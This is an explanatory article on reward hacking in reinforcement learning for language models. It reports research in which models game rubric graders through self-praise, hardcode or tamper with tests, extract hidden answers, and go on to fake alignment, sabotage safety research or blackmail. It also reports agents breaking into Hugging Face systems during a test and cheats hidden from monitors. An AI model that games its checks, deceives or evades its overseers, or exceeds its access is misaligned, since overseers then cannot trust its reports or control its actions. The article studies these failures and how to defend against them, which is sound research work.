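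Graders also give higher scores for features unrelated to the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such biases to study them in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a particular layout or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and its rubric score without the bonus then levelled off or fell.

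Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. A general benchmark can miss this kind of damage. After the equivalent training on instruction-following data, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, about the same as its 10.3 before training.

The policy found a planted feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. On the instruction-following data, it began to exploit the chosen words after about 116 steps and self-praise only after 478. Early in training, good answers contained the words slightly more often than bad answers did, and contained self-praise much less often. Rewarding good answers therefore made the words more frequent even before the policy discovered the bonus. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the runs show how such a habit spreads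 but not how often it arises with ordinary judges.

### Answers that meet the criteria and read badly

A better grader can't correct for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

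They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. The trained policy's ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the answers went from meeting 28% of the first kind to 43%, while the figure for the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. The answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. As in the burn example, an author can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

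Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not train on rebalanced rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues earlier found that removing all pitfall criteria left their HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. That seems to contradict the explanation, but HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward what an answer contains, so the test could easily have missed a loss of quality. In the later experiment, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the original model. A higher score on a rubric benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better answers overall.

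No people judged these answers, and a patient or doctor might value completeness more than the panel did. The loss was also smaller in science, where the policy trained with the stronger grader won 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics. But all four policies lost overall quality by this measure, and the loss was at least twice as large with the weaker grader.

### Repairing the criteria

The simplest fix is to add a criterion when a fault appears. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, some policies satisfied the checklist by giving an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant information and suit the context. This item is much closer to an overall judgement than to a narrow criterion, and the method seems to have needed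 it.

Rubrics can also change during training. People writing a rubric in advance can't anticipate the habits that a policy will develop, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that add criteria as these habits emerge. One of them finds what the current rubric misses by comparing pairs of answers, although rubrics were meant to replace such comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues list this kind of revision as a next step for their own experiments, along with changing the weights and adding criteria about faults.

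*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the list the policy trains on varies between steps. This should make it harder to tailor answers to particular items, but it can't supply an item that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that all methods that act only during training leave the rubric's faults in place, and it proposes repairing rubrics before training begins.

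A developer can also stop training before it does harm. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four runs the gap tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weaker grader it stopped shrinking at about the time real progress stopped. However, the panel's score also depends on the rubric, so this signal can reveal that the policy is fooling the grader but not that the rubric lacks a criterion.

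### The work left to people

Lists of criteria greatly reduce the number of answers people have to compare, but someone still has to decide what belongs on the list. Mu and colleagues assumed that the people responsible for a model had already agreed on a policy about dangerous requests, and the rules only put that policy into a form a grader could apply. A model can do most of the rubric writing, but it did this best when given a good reference answer. RLBFF needed thousands of people to explain what they liked and disliked.

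The weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained with rubrics that had no importance labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, slightly above the 37.2% with the full rubrics, while training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. This test has the same limitation as their test of pitfalls, and the judge could still infer which criteria mattered most.

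When Mu and colleagues set large weights by hand instead of fitting them, the policy was about as safe as the one trained on human safety data and refused fewer harmless requests, but it refused more of them than the policy with fitted weights. Fitting can find weights that put answers in a chosen order, but people have to decide how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

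## Passing tests as the reward, and cheating on them

A policy can satisfy a rubric by fooling the model that grades it. When the task is to write a program, developers can run the program on test cases instead of using a grader model, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the popularity of reinforcement learning for code to such tests, because they always give the same result and developers can run them in large numbers. But the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, not on how the policy made them pass. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on tests also behaved worse in tasks unrelated to code.

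### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose the task is to write a program that identifies leap years. The tests cover 1900 and 2023, which were not leap years, and 2024, which was. The policy receives a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Tests passed | Other years | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full calendar rule | 3 of 3 | Always right | 1 |
| Checks only whether the year divides by four | 2 of 3 | Right from 1901 to 2099 | 0 |
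| Stores the three expected answers | 3 of 3 | Useless | 1 |
| Interferes with the tests so that they report success | 3 of 3, falsely | Useless | 1 |

The last two programs are examples of reward hacking, or cheating. They earn the full reward, while a genuine attempt that gives the wrong answer for one year in a century earns nothing.

By the KL formula, a cheat that earns the same reward as a correct program doesn't gain on it, but that only helps if the policy finds honest solutions. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts cheat and that cheating always works. If training then favours passing attempts very strongly, the policy ends up with these shares:

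| Honest attempts that pass | Share of cheats after training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 1% | 67% |
| None, because the task is impossible | 100% |

Very hard tasks and broken ones are therefore the most likely to teach cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked models' true performance separately from the reward they were trained on. Cheating began as true performance levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. This fits the idea that cheating takes over when honest progress stops. However, a model that switches to cheating also stops improving at the real task, so the timing alone can't show which came first. The cheating also carried over to two programming benchmarks outside the training tasks, with lower rates on the harder one, where cheating is more difficult.

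### From cheating on tests to misbehaviour elsewhere

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks with exploitable tests, taken from Anthropic's production training. They made sure it knew about possible cheats, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training the model on synthetic documents about them. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, none of which the reward measured. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes behaviour worse in unrelated situations.

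In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers, so that no correct program could pass, and included hints about ways to cheat in the prompt. They trained the model with GRPO for only 24 steps.

They then tested the model outside coding. In one scenario, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm and would gain influence if a human manager were caught breaking the rules, so it had a reason to invent a violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also led it through 101 other scenarios and graded eight aspects of its behaviour. The overall score is the average of these ten measurements, and a higher score means worse behaviour. The ranges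 below cover separate training runs.

| Training | Learned to cheat? | Misbehaviour outside coding |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | No clear rise |
| Loopholes open | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loopholes open, with a prompt that allows cheating | Yes | About the same as without cheating |
| Documents in favour of cheating, then loopholes open | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The KL formula treats every prompt separately, so in the ideal case a reward for code would not change how the model behaves at a trading firm. Here, that behavior got worse as cheating became more common.

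The third row shows the effect of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this the most reliable remedy they tried. The model still learns to cheat, so cheating alone can't explain the misbehaviour in the second row. Jose and Stastny propose that models have already learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating makes that conduct more likely too. When the prompt permits cheating, it no longer breaks a rule, and the association has less effect.

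The researchers tested whether they could weaken the association before reinforcement learning, so that a developer would not need to control every later prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own cheats. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the model that had never seen the documents. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the result held when the researchers left that scenario out.

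Documents of this kind could create a new association. After reading that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat judged actions this way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds associations more easily than it overrides them, at least at the scale they tested. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor predictor of how a reward will change its behaviour.

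### Preference training that missed agent tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues also applied RLHF to a model that had learned to cheat. Training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it uses tools and works through many steps. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts worked better.

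Anthropic found a similar gap in its released models. The company's *Teaching Claude why* explains that almost all of Claude 4's alignment training was chat-based RLHF without tool use. This had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but not for a test in which an agent could resort to harmful actions such as blackmail.

Anthropic considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The alignment data might have rewarded bad behaviour, other training might have had harmful side effects, or the safety training might have had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. When it ran a smaller version of its training, focused on alignment data, misbehaviour in the agent test fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

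This is the company's own diagnosis, but it matters because the company doesn't mainly blame coding rewards. Preference training can fail to cover agent tasks even when no other reward has taught the model to misbehave.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model a general rule against cheating would prevent this. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, five rules, including one never to game an evaluation. The model learned the rules from synthetic documents, example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model judged whether its answers followed them.

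The training reduced cheating on short written tasks. In one of these, the model had to write a thank-you note and was told that the grade would depend on a count of phrases such as "grateful". But on a set of programming tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated about as often as before.

The researchers then trained models with and without the rules on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On new programming problems with impossible tests, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the rules also learned to cheat on such problems, but on the short written tasks they still cheated only about half as often as the original model.

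Next, they kept rewarding answers that followed the rules during the coding training. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions whose answers the Claude judge graded, including some about not gaming a metric. Cheating on the programming problems did not fall. The model could earn one reward for good answers about cheating and another for cheating, because the two rewards came from different kinds of prompt.

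A separate experiment suggests that the models had not simply forgotten the rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. In models with the rules, 92% of the harmful answers included reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% in the original model after the same training. One model with the rules reasoned that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon".

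A model judge supplied the reward for following the rules, so the experiment did not test human preference data. The researchers also warn that they studied one small model, and that rewarding rule-following in long coding tasks might have worked better than rewarding it in single answers. If so, this would support the lesson from Anthropic's experience that preference training has to include the situations where the model will work.

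### Objections to the experiments

The researchers encouraged cheating by supplying hints, and Jose and Stastny also made honest success impossible. The resulting rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cheat in ordinary training. This setup doesn't undermine the comparison between the runs, which showed that closing the loopholes or stating in the prompt that cheating was allowed largely prevented the wider misbehaviour in the same model.

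A more serious objection is that models that learn to cheat don't always misbehave much in other ways. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no extreme misbehaviour outside code after the coding training, and the models took harmful actions in an agent test only slightly more often than before. One model with the rules also lied more on a test of honesty, but ordinary training on fixing bugs had the same effect, so learning to cheat may not have caused it.

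The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another outside replication that measured no benefit from it. These experiments used different models and coding tasks, so it is unclear which difference matters. For now, it seems best to treat wider misbehaviour as a risk of rewarding cheats rather than a regular result of it.

The tests outside coding are artificial too. They give the model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, and other language models grade the result. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models that faced the same tests than for predicting behavior in normal use. A score of 0.3 doesn't mean a model would misbehave in three out of ten ordinary tasks.

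One could also argue that the problem is badly written tests, not narrow rewards. The runs with closed loopholes support this view, and preference rewards can have loopholes too, as Wen and colleagues showed when people approved wrong but persuasive answers. Tests that no model could exploit would remove most of the danger described here, but models get better at finding faults in tests as they get better at programming.

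### Cheating by 2026 models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this difficulty when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

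The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

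These test results don't show what reward taught the model to cheat. But a training reward also has to distinguish cheats from successes. If the scorer misses the cheats, they earn the same reward as the successes in the last row, and training makes cheating more common.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. It judged that they mainly sought to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks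 "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the test. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so there is no independent check on OpenAI's account of them.

### Remedies and their limits

Closing loopholes removes the cause of cheating, but developers have to find them first. OpenAI had invested heavily in doing so, yet one agent in training still found an unknown weakness in the testing interface. The agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

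Developers can also look for cheating and penalise it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with inoculation prompting in Qwen3-4B. One set of tasks let the model overwrite the tests for its code, and another partly rewarded it for flattering people in medical conversations. With the best interventions, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loopholes.

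A penalty works only on cheating that is detected, and the rest still earns the reward. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts of cheating to three Claude models acting as monitors. On the more realistic programming tasks, all three caught a smaller share of cheats by the models with the rules than by the original model. The models with the rules seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of the model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions. METR has a related concern that a future model showing much less misbehaviour may have learned to avoid detection.

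Inoculation prompting has a different limit. At best it prevents the wider misbehaviour, but the model still cheats and may learn to do so sooner, which is a poor result for anyone who wants working code.

OpenAI now makes more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. It also rewards a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so honest attempts can earn a reward on impossible tasks. In the earlier calculation, cheats made up all the rewarded attempts on such a task. If another 5% of attempts correctly reported the fault and earned the same reward, cheats would make up 29% of rewarded attempts, or 17% if the grader also caught half the cheats.

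OpenAI's post gives no results for these graders and doesn't explain how they judge attempts. A program can count passed tests, but whether a shortcut is acceptable often depends on what the person who set the task would have allowed. For example, copying existing code is normal in much programming work, but it was cheating in the task where the agent had to recreate the software. To tell the difference, a grader has to judge the whole attempt, so its reward is no longer narrow.
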